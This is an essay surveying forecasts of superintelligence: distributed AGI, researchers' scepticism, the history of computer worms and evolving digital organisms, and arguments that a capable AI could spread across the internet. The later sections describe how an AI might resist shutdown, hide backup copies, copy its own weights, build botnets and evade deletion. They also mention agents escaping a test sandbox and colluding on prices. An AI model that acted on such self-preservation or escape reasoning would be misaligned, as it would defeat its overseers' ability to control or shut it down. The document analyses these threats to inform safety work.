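Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task. For example, one service might propose a better way to train AI, another run the experiments and a third check the results. None would have a goal beyond its current job, but together they could improve AI, including themselves, so an intelligence explosion would not require one machine that rewrites itself.

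Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to today's agents. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might write a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combining the results.

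They expect this mainly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and a specialised model may stay slightly cheaper even if the best one falls in price. Shared standards let agents find and use one another's skills. The group might become more capable gradually, but a much better program for dividing up the work could cause a fast takeoff even in a distributed system.

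Part of the case has weakened because individual agents can now do more by themselves and so need fewer partners, although the argument about cost still applies. The paper noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached at least 16 hours.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which groups of agents outperform single ones, but good results require a shared objective and members who contribute different things. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea beyond human level, to groups of AGIs that might run fully automated corporations. Its extreme case is a group of copies of one agent. Copies should be easy to coordinate, but they lack the specialisation that lets human organisations achieve more than their members could separately.

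People who expect a single leader can accept much of this. The 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* are such a collective, all belonging to one company. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) leaves open whether AGI will be a single system or a collective, and proposes monitoring for both. A patchwork would be harder to spot, because there might be no single system to test and no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can, across a wide enough range of subjects.

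### Many systems, little human control

Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs that advance together could still leave people behind. Moravec warned that a community that taxes its robot companies too heavily will drive them away. He also expected the companies to understand their customers well enough to manipulate them, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Moravec still gave people a role as voters and customers. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, described an economy that hardly needs them. An automated investment fund might beat Wall Street because it has no managers to pay. If such funds owned automated companies with robot workers, people could become irrelevant to most economic activity. This would not require any machine to seize power, because each step would make money for whoever took it.

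Having many systems also gives more chances for one to go wrong. If twenty independent systems each had a 5 percent chance of acquiring harmful goals, the chance of at least one acquiring them would be 64 percent. The others might be able to restrain it, which was the purpose of Moravec's police clauses, but they might not try. Safety checks take time and computing power, so, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, careful agents could lose business to careless ones.

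Agents might also act together against people's interests. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. They think a market of agents may still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's reasoning. That advantage is smallest when agents collude in this way, since there are no messages to intercept.

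## The view that superintelligence is distant or a mistaken idea

Many AI researchers have doubted the assumption, shared by forecasters who expect one winner and those who expect many, that machines will one day far surpass people. Some think superintelligence is possible but so far off that planning for it wastes effort. Others think the idea itself is confused, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have much more of. Rapid progress can weaken the claim that superintelligence is far off, but it doesn't by itself refute the objection to the concept.

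### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known sceptics about superintelligence, were also members. After months of email and phone calls, most of the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

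Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup that studied these ideas suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and returning attention to nearer problems. It still saw value in research on how to check what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that separated its possible forms, to help judge how likely each one was.

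That last request is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure people, because it is hard to be confident that something is unlikely before anyone has defined it properly. The chairs published no vote, probability or date, so "low likelihood" could have meant one in ten or one in a million. They also didn't explain why the scientists were comfortable. The closest they came was to say that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. They contrasted this with 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar because genetic engineering was moving so fast.

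A separate subgroup, on shorter-term problems, worried that future computer viruses and worms, even without superintelligence, might learn about particular people and organisations over long periods and then use that knowledge in damaging and possibly secret ways. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they recommended research on security and intrusion detection before any evidence of one appeared.

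According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the scientists also pointed to existing worms and viruses that "defy extermination" and could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence, a comparison that has more to do with persistence than cleverness. They generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, which is close to what Vinge and Dyson had imagined. The headline was therefore misleading about the meeting. Horvitz told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion", and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Mitchell went into the meeting thinking that Kurzweil was far off in his predictions, and came out wanting to speak up about the vast amounts of personal data that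 companies and others were collecting.

*Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with two commentaries. In one, the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel read the report as a reflection of the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, and he pointed to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as a promising result of brain research. He wrote that dismissing human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". In the other commentary, Vinge praised the panel's interest in collaboration between people and computers and didn't dispute its scepticism.

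Arel had found a real weakness. If progress depends on a breakthrough, slow progress beforehand says little about when the breakthrough will come. But he had no evidence that it would come soon, and his bet on deep learning could easily have failed. (Selman later described how much opinion in the field had changed.)

### Researchers' own reasons

Alexander Kruel's interviews with researchers for the community blog LessWrong give more of the reasoning. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates them to 2011–2013 and reproduces the email in which Kruel told researchers that he was not a journalist. He wrote to any prominent researcher he could find and published every answer he had permission to use. Some people didn't reply, so the interviews are more useful as a source of arguments than as evidence of how common each opinion was.

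One question was how likely a human-level AI would be to "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within "hours/days/< 5 years". Michael Littman worked on machines that learn by trial and error, and Nils Nilsson was one of the founders of AI research. Abram Demski was a doctoral student, and Shane Legg had recently co-founded the company DeepMind.

| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI by | Massive superhuman intelligence within hours / days / five years | Human extinction from badly made AI |
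|---|---|---|---|
| Littman | 2062 | about 0 / about 0 / 1% | close to zero |
| Nilsson | 2050 | 5% / 50% / 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Demski | 2027 | near zero for all three; 1% / 5% / 90% if it gained computing power | about 0.1% |
| Legg | 2028 | no figure: "could be very fast, could be impossible" | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of human-level AI |

Nilsson and Littman were answering different questions, so Nilsson's figures are less alarming than they look next to Littman's. Nilsson counted a machine as superhuman if it could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people, a much lower standard than Littman had in mind.

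Littman's reason was that intelligence "involves experimenting with the world and seeing what works", so a machine can't gain much of it by examining itself. This is one of the better objections to a takeoff lasting hours. It is weaker for AI research than for, say, medicine, because an AI researcher's experiments mostly run on computers. Even there the experiments take time, which is what holds back the automated researchers in *AI 2027*. (Littman's dates deserve less weight. He later explained that he got 2050, his year for a 10 percent chance, by extending a line on a graph about a famous logic problem, and apologised for being flip.)

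Demski thought a self-improving machine would keep gaining knowledge but would run short of processing power, which it could not get by rewriting its own code. If it copied itself or otherwise got hold of more computers, his estimate for five years rose from near zero to 90 percent. On his view, spreading through a network could cause an intelligence explosion, whereas most writers describe a machine that becomes superintelligent first and then escapes.

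Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase", because every living species has evolved to solve the problems of its own niche. He wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog, and considered a pot plant more likely than an AI to take over the world. He thought the danger was people relying too much on stupid AI.

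Language models have advanced faster than several of the interviewees forecast. John Tromp, who studied the game of Go, expected computers to be good only at well-defined, specialised tasks for the rest of his life, which he took to be about 40 more years. Hector Levesque, who thought the risk from AI was low, said he would expect human-level machines within five years of a computer reading as well as a ten-year-old. Models probably reached that level around 2023, by most tests. By his reasoning, human-level AI should then arrive by about 2028, which is also Legg's date. Legg told TIME that when he used to bring up such forecasts, "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

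### Counting the sceptics

By 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed alarm about superintelligence, and journalists asked researchers to respond. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy, since a machine can be very good at solving problems without having any aims of its own. The founders of Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested, were doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) directed readers to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. He had found equally eminent researchers who took the risks seriously, so the field could look calm or worried depending on who was quoted.

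Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle this with a poll. In March 2016 he sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 fellows of the AAAI, an honour reserved for distinguished researchers, and asked when they thought the field would achieve it. Eighty replied:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
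| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that the poll had no question about threats. Bostrom's argument for concern did not depend on superintelligence being close, so someone could expect it in forty years and still think it dangerous. Dafoe and Russell also cited a larger survey in which many researchers gave a bad outcome a substantial chance.

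They were right about this, because the "more than 25 years" answer covered any date from 2041 on, including 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. But the poll does show that very few of the researchers who answered expected superintelligence before 2041, and that a quarter thought it would never come. All 80 expected no superintelligence in Bostrom's sense within ten years, and none had appeared when that period ended in March 2026.

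### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave his reasons for scepticism in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Three of the "sins" relate most directly to superintelligence.

Brooks thought that one mistake was to confuse performance with competence, by watching a machine do one task well and crediting it with all the abilities of a human who could do that task. For example, if a person described a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in the park", we would assume they also knew roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same description without any of that knowledge.

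The Frisbee example is out of date, because current models can both label the photograph and answer the questions, but the mistake it illustrates is still easy to make. A model may pass a professional exam and then fail at a part of the job that any qualified person would get right, and nobody could tell this from the exam result.

Another sin is to assume that exponential growth will continue. Brooks's example is the iPod. The storage that Apple offered for about $400 doubled roughly every year for several years and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the iPhone with the most storage that year had 256. Engineers could have kept increasing the storage, but customers had no use for so much in their pockets.

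This is a good reason to distrust any extrapolation, but we can't use it to predict when a particular trend will stop. Since Brooks wrote, the task lengths that METR measures have kept doubling. Lack of demand seems unlikely to end this trend, because an agent that can work alone for a week is worth much more to a business than one that can work for a day. Shortages of chips, electricity or money are more plausible limits.

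Brooks also objected that deployment is slow. He had seen factories running computers on Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. He thought superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise, because increasingly capable machines would spread gradually and people would adapt along the way. In predictions published in January 2018, he gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

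Slow deployment is probably the strongest of the three arguments against forecasts of sudden economic change. It is a much weaker argument against an intelligence explosion inside a company, which needs no customers. Brooks's example may even support forecasts that AI will spread through networks. A computer that has not been replaced since the 1990s slows the adoption of AI, but it is also easy to break into if it is connected to the internet.

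### The argument about language models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually. But he argues that language models, the field's main approach, won't do so because they learn from text and lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict the results of their actions.

One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error from which the answer can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

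The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Newer models often notice their errors and go back, and they usually do better on harder problems when they write out more of their working. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time must produce far more text than the formula would allow at any realistic error rate. So the argument, at least in its simple form, no longer fits what models can do.

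In January 2022, he also doubted that any model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, since nobody writes this down. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about such situations.

LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^15 bytes, some 50 times the text used to train the largest language models when he made the comparison in 2024. The byte count exaggerates the difference, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and blind children learn about the world too. Yet children learn to handle unfamiliar objects with far less practice than robots need, and LeCun could be right that this takes a different kind of learning. If he is, machines might surpass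 people at mathematics and programming long before they can tidy a kitchen. Such machines would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but they might be able to automate AI research or break into computers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a related criticism. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) he argued that larger neural networks would remain unreliable unless developers combined them with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. His forecast was poor on ability, since models improved enormously over the next four years, but better on reliability, since they still state falsehoods with confidence. Marcus also points out that the best systems now write and run ordinary computer code, which he counts as the combination he called for.

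To his credit, Marcus said in advance what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet that by 2029 no AI would manage three of these five tasks:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
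- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Models have made large advances on four of the five tasks. Marcus's prediction about cooking looks the safest, and the words "reliably" and "any" leave room to dispute whether a model has met the conditions for code and proofs. Even if he loses the bet, he could still be right that the systems that met those conditions fall well short of AGI.

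### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. They separate the invention of new methods from product development and adoption, and argue that adoption can stay almost as slow as before even when methods improve quickly.

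Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption is sensible in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also point out that the number of users can be a misleading measure of how much AI is used. In 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since then. Better models alone would not refute their view, because they expect models to improve.

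They object that the concept of superintelligence conflates intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change the world. People have become vastly more powerful over the past ten thousand years with much the same brains, because they acquired better tools and institutions. They argue that an AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that what matters is how much power people give it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has written with Marcus, had raised the same point in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he disagreed with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about how much power greater intelligence brings, and about how hard it is to build a machine that people can turn off.

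Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, which is fairer than comparing it with unaided people, but they assume that the AI people use is trustworthy. If people rely on AI to monitor other AI, and both have the same fault, AI helps them much less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful because language models have beaten human persuaders in several experiments, though the stakes were usually small.

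"AI as Normal Technology" recommends controlling AI with ordinary engineering methods, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. OpenAI was using one such control, a sealed test environment, when its agents got out in July 2026. A defender of the normal-technology view can answer that engineers learn from failures and will build the next environment better. Engineers did learn this way from boilers and aircraft, whose failures stayed where they happened, but the approach would work less well for a program that could copy itself to other computers before anyone had finished the investigation.

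## Early forecasts of programs living and spreading in networks

People worried about software spreading out of control long before any software seemed intelligent. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a "tapeworm" program moves through a computer network and rebuilds any part of itself that somebody deletes, so nobody can stop it without destroying the network. In the early 1970s, an engineer on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, had already written a simpler program, Creeper, which moved from one computer to another and ran on each. A later version sometimes copied itself as well, so a second program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies to shut down.

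### The worm at Xerox

Computer scientists took the word *worm* from Brunner's novel. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described software that ran on idle computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than a hundred networked machines went unused for long periods, especially at night. Each worm consisted of segments running on different computers. A segment messaged one computer after another until it found a free one, then made that computer restart and load a copy of the segment over the network. The segments exchanged regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found another computer to replace it. One worm displayed a cartoon on screens around the building each morning, and another telephoned people to wake them up.

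One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation*, this caused no alarm at first. But when someone restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again, and some of the computers that might still be running segments of the worm were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency message that told every segment to shut down. It stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted, so that each machine crashed when it loaded the copy and the worm, still a segment short, moved on to another.

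A worm could also grow without any corruption. If someone disconnected the middle of the network, each segment of a two-segment worm would treat the other as dead and start a replacement. After the network was reconnected, there would be two worms of two segments each. Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information, and they wrote a separate program that could shut down any worm that grew too large. After that, some worms ran for weeks without trouble.

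The Xerox worm was a mild version of Brunner's story. The Xerox computers cooperated with it by reporting that they were idle and accepting the program it sent. The emergency stop worked because the worm's programmers had written it to respond to the stop, which a hostile programmer would not do.

### Viruses and the limits of detection

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a *virus* as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Unlike a worm, which runs on its own, a virus runs when somebody runs an infected program, and it then has all of that person's permissions. If a colleague runs the same program, the virus can infect the colleague's programs too, and then those of anyone who runs them.

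In November 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of writing a computer virus as an experiment for a security seminar. He wrote it in eight hours, hid it in a new program that displayed the structure of files, and announced the program on a shared computer's bulletin board. In each of five trials, he had complete control of the computer within an hour, and once within five minutes. Even people who knew about the trials ran infected programs. Cohen avoided exploiting any bugs because he wanted to show that ordinary sharing was enough for a virus to spread. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

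He later tested his virus on a computer with military-style security rules. It moved from a lower security level to a higher one, because the rules were meant to stop secrets from moving down and allowed programs to move up.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also proved that no program can always tell viruses from other programs. Suppose that a detector, *D*, is always right. Somebody could then write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other files only if *D* classifies it as harmless. Either answer from *D* would be wrong, so *D* cannot exist. Cohen showed that detecting viruses by their behaviour has the same problem.

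Despite this proof, a detector that makes a few mistakes may still be very useful. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, pointed out in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) that a program could catch every virus by flagging every file. The hard part is catching most viruses without too many false alarms. Cohen himself wrote that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it.

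Cohen's remarks about removing viruses matter more for the question of control. If people keep using a computer while someone cleans it, the virus can reinfect programs that are already clean. The cleaning program then has to spread faster than the virus, or people have to stop using at least part of the system. The only policy he could prove safe was isolation, which would mean giving up the benefits of sharing.

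### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. Unlike the Xerox worm, it broke into computers, by using a debugging feature in a common mail program, sending another program more text than it could safely handle, and guessing passwords.

Morris did not want copies to pile up, so the worm checked whether a computer already had one. But administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report an infection, so he had the worm ignore every seventh such report and install itself anyway. This rate was far too high, and computers ran so many copies that they became extremely slow. Administrators noticed within hours. They analyzed the program, shared fixes and had largely removed it within days.

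The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when somebody guessed that about 60,000 computers were connected and that the worm might have infected 10 percent of them. Writers often repeat this guess as if it were a measurement. Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*, reported that John McAfee, a pioneer of the antivirus industry, had overestimated the damage tenfold the next morning. Spafford wrote only that the worm had reached thousands of machines.

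### Evolution without an author

All these programs did what a person had written them to do, or failed through a mistake that a person could correct. Moravec, the roboticist who forecast competing robot companies, thought that programs living wild in computers and networks could evolve even if nobody intended it, and his book *Mind Children* (1988) includes a chapter on them. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes biological evolution as driven by blind chance, yet able to make progress by "burying its many mistakes and replicating its few successes".

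The same reasoning applies to any program that copies itself with occasional errors. Most errors would break the copy, but a copy that became harder to notice or delete would leave more descendants. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the first program were a prank or an abandoned experiment.

Cohen had dismissed the idea that a virus could arise spontaneously, comparing it to monkeys typing one by chance. This is a good argument against a virus appearing from nothing, but it doesn't apply once a self-copying program exists. A more serious obstacle is that almost any random change breaks ordinary software. If Shoch and Hupp were right about their runaway worm, a copying error had produced a program that did nothing except crash.

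### Tierra and the reserve for digital organisms

*Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990) reported that some scientists were considering constructive uses for self-copying programs. Thomas Ray, a rainforest ecologist at the University of Delaware who wanted to watch evolution happen, bred such programs. According to Dibbell, Ray first planned to let programs mutate in the machine language of a real computer, but gave this up because they might escape and prove well adapted to other computers of the same type. Instead, he simulated a computer inside a real one and gave it a language in which almost any sequence of instructions would do something. He called this world Tierra and included a "Reaper" that deleted programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

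Ray started Tierra with a single 80-byte program that could copy itself. A 79-byte version soon appeared and displaced it. A 45-byte program appeared later that was too short to copy itself, so it used the copying instructions of larger programs nearby. Some larger programs then became immune to these parasites by no longer registering where they were in memory. Ray had designed neither the parasites nor the defence. But none of Tierra's programs became much larger or more complicated than the first one.

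In 1994 Ray proposed a "biodiversity reserve" for digital organisms across the internet. Thousands of volunteers would run Tierra on their computers' spare processing time. He hoped that such a large and changeable environment would favour more complex programs, much as animal life diversified in the Cambrian period. People would search the reserve for useful programs, breed them, remove their ability to reproduce, and translate them into ordinary programming languages.

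Ray argued that the organisms could not escape, because they could run only on Tierra's simulated computer. He told Dibbell that this explanation "quiets the nervous people, but some of them continue to look nervous". Danny Hillis, whose computer company had supported the work, expected the main difficulty to be political. He doubted that people would give up even spare processing time to programs that were of no use to them.

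In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) thought that evolution inside computers might eventually produce intelligent beings so unlike us that we would have trouble recognising them. He gave no date. He did not expect them to develop from computer viruses or worms, which he described as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution".

Spafford agreed that viruses did not evolve, and he concluded that they were not alive. He compared them with a list of nine properties of living things and found that they reproduce, carry a description of themselves and interact with their surroundings. But they have no metabolism of their own, since the computer uses the same electricity whether or not a virus is running, and they change only when programmers rewrite them.

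He worried more about the danger of studying them, which he compared to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax. Experience had shown that nobody could recall a virus after its release, and that even viruses meant to be harmless did damage through bugs. He suggested that researchers build computing environments so different from ordinary ones that a virus could not work outside them.

Although Spafford's article did not mention Tierra, Ray had built much the kind of environment Spafford recommended. They would probably have disagreed more about the reserve, since Spafford thought it irresponsible to encourage self-copying code in uncontrolled settings and Ray wanted to put it on thousands of other people's computers. Ray's safety argument depended on Tierra having no flaw that would let a program affect the computer running it. That assumption seems risky, because parasites Ray did not foresee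 had already evolved in Tierra.

The physicist Mark Ludwig challenged the claim that viruses could not evolve. Some viruses already scrambled part of their code differently in each copy to avoid detection. In late 1993 Ludwig published a tool that let them pass successful disguises on to their descendants, so ordinary viruses could have variation, inheritance and selection. Spafford had thought that a virus able to evolve would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on, but Ludwig's tool showed that a much smaller virus could evolve in a limited way. However, only the disguise evolved, and Spafford counted only changes in what a virus could do, so he and Ray were still right by that standard.

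Ray got a network version of Tierra running, and in 1998 he and the programmer Joseph Hart reported results from machines whose owners had agreed to take part. They started with a program that already had two types of "cell", one for gathering information about other machines and one for reproduction. Its descendants kept both types through long periods of evolution but did not produce the burst of new forms Ray had hoped for.

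### Spreading without understanding

Another researcher in the field, Chris Langton, told Dibbell that "we're just going to have to live with" computer viruses. He also expected networks to become complex enough to support many kinds of independently evolving programs. He was right that viruses would persist, but people still wrote the new ones. The Jerusalem virus, which had circulated since about 1987, was still one of the most commonly reported in 1995, although the antivirus industry was spending tens of millions of dollars a year. Spafford expected existing viruses to keep circulating for many years even if nobody wrote another. Scientists on the AAAI panel later compared this persistence to a cockroach's.

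Cohen suggested studying viruses with the mathematics of infectious disease, which helps to explain how such simple programs last so long. Let *p* be the share of computers infected, *b* the rate at which each infected computer would infect others if all the rest were clean, and *c* the rate at which owners clean infected computers. If a clean computer can catch the infection again, the simplest model is

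d*p*/d*t* = *bp*(1 − *p*) − *cp*

When the infection rate *b* is smaller than the cleaning rate *c*, the infection dies out. When *b* is larger, the infected share of computers settles at 1 − *c*/*b*. For example, if *b* is 0.5 a week and *c* is 0.4 a week, a fifth of all computers stay infected indefinitely. If owners raised the cleaning rate above 0.5 a week, the infection would die out.

The equation has no term for intelligence. A program can persist without understanding computers or people, as long as it spreads faster than people remove it. Intelligence could still change the result by helping a program find new ways in, which raises *b*, or hide from people trying to remove it, which lowers *c*. The Morris worm could not devise new ways to do either. Once administrators had closed the holes that Morris knew about, it could not find others, whereas a worm driven by a language model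 might be able to look for them.

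## The case that a capable AI could take hold of the internet

The Morris worm copied itself because Morris had written it to do so. In the 2000s, researchers began to describe programs that would spread without anyone writing the copying instructions. A system working towards almost any goal might work out that extra copies of itself, or control of more computers, would help. If people blocked one way of spreading, the system could look for another.

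### A chess robot that resists being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives*, written in 2007 and published in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro began with a robot that only plays chess. He argued that unless its designers took great care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would have reason to do this even if it did not hate or fear people, because it could win no games while switched off and would win more with more computing power.

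Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

Suppose an AI agent has a job that takes ten days, and each day there is a 5 percent chance that somebody switches it off. It has about a 60 percent chance of finishing. If it hides a backup that can take over the work, it will finish almost every time. An agent that picks the action with the best chance of success will make the backup, even if its job is to tidy a database.

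Some goals don't have this effect. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI trying to use as few resources as possible. An agent whose job takes a minute also has little to gain from a backup copy of itself. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, objected in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics because cooperation is beneficial. That may hold for a system that has to live among equals, but it is less reassuring for one that no longer needs anyone's help.

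Omohundro's argument fits some AI systems better than others. A language model that only predicts text has no obvious use for a backup. But developers also train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and those agents are closer to the chess robot.

### What each step requires

A motive to spread is only the beginning. The full argument has five steps, and most of them require much less than superintelligence.

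| Step | What the AI needs |
|---|---|
| It gains from staying on and acquiring resources | A goal that takes time, and enough understanding to know that people could switch it off |
| It copies itself | Access to its own weights |
| It finds somewhere to run the copies | Money to rent computers, or the skill to break into them |
| It spreads until there is no single place to switch it off | Persistence, which the worms of the 1980s already had |
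| The copies earn money, persuade people or attack | Anything from the skill of an ordinary fraudster to far more than any human has |

Only the last step could require superintelligence, and only if the aim is to overpower everyone. Ordinary criminals already hijack computers and run frauds. The difficulty of copying an AI depends less on its intelligence than on where its weights are stored. Copying an open-weight model takes no special skill, but a company's best model is stored on guarded machines, and getting it out might take exceptional skill, help from a thief or an employee's carelessness. A mediocre open-weight model may therefore spread more easily than a company's best one.

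The fourth step is mostly arithmetic. A single surviving copy could start again, so people would have to delete every copy. Suppose they have a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting any given copy, independent of the others. They would then delete all of 100 copies 37 percent of the time, but all of 1,000 copies only about once in 23,000 attempts.

But copies of one program tend to hide in similar ways, so a tool that finds one may find nearly all of them. Administrators could clear the Morris worm because every copy worked the same way. An AI that could invent a different hiding place for each copy would come closer to the 1-in-23,000 case. Intelligence therefore helps at this step, even though a worm can complete it without any.

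### From superintelligence to ordinary crime

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover scenario in which escape onto the internet is a middle step. The AI first improves itself until it is far better than people at strategy, persuasion and hacking, then prepares in secret. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet or breaks out. Spreading online gives it more hardware and knowledge, and it earns money, legally or otherwise, to buy more of both. Finally, when nobody can stop it, it begins to act openly.

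The AI in this scenario is already superintelligent when it reaches the network, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant can put off worrying about the scenario. Bostrom offered it as an illustration and gave no date.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described a less demanding scenario in *The Precipice* (2020). His AI hides thousands of backup copies on badly secured computers around the world. It then hijacks millions more machines to form a botnet, steals money through them, and uses the money to pay people, or blackmails them. Ord pointed out that human hackers and criminals had already done all of these things. The AI then has roughly the power of a well-funded criminal organisation but is much harder to get rid of, since governments would have to erase every hard drive that might hold a copy.

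That is true of each step taken separately. It is weaker evidence that one system could do them all in sequence without anyone interrupting, and police have dismantled large criminal botnets. Ord also recognised that a criminal organisation does not control humanity. He called the next stage more speculative and suggested several ways it might go, one of which was taking over most of the world's computers. (His estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years covers every route, so it is not an estimate for this one.)

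### Rogue replication

METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can finish, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. It describes agents that nobody controls, which earn or steal money, spend it on computers and run more copies of themselves. A population of agents about as competent as human criminals would be enough to pose this threat, and no single system would have to dominate the others.

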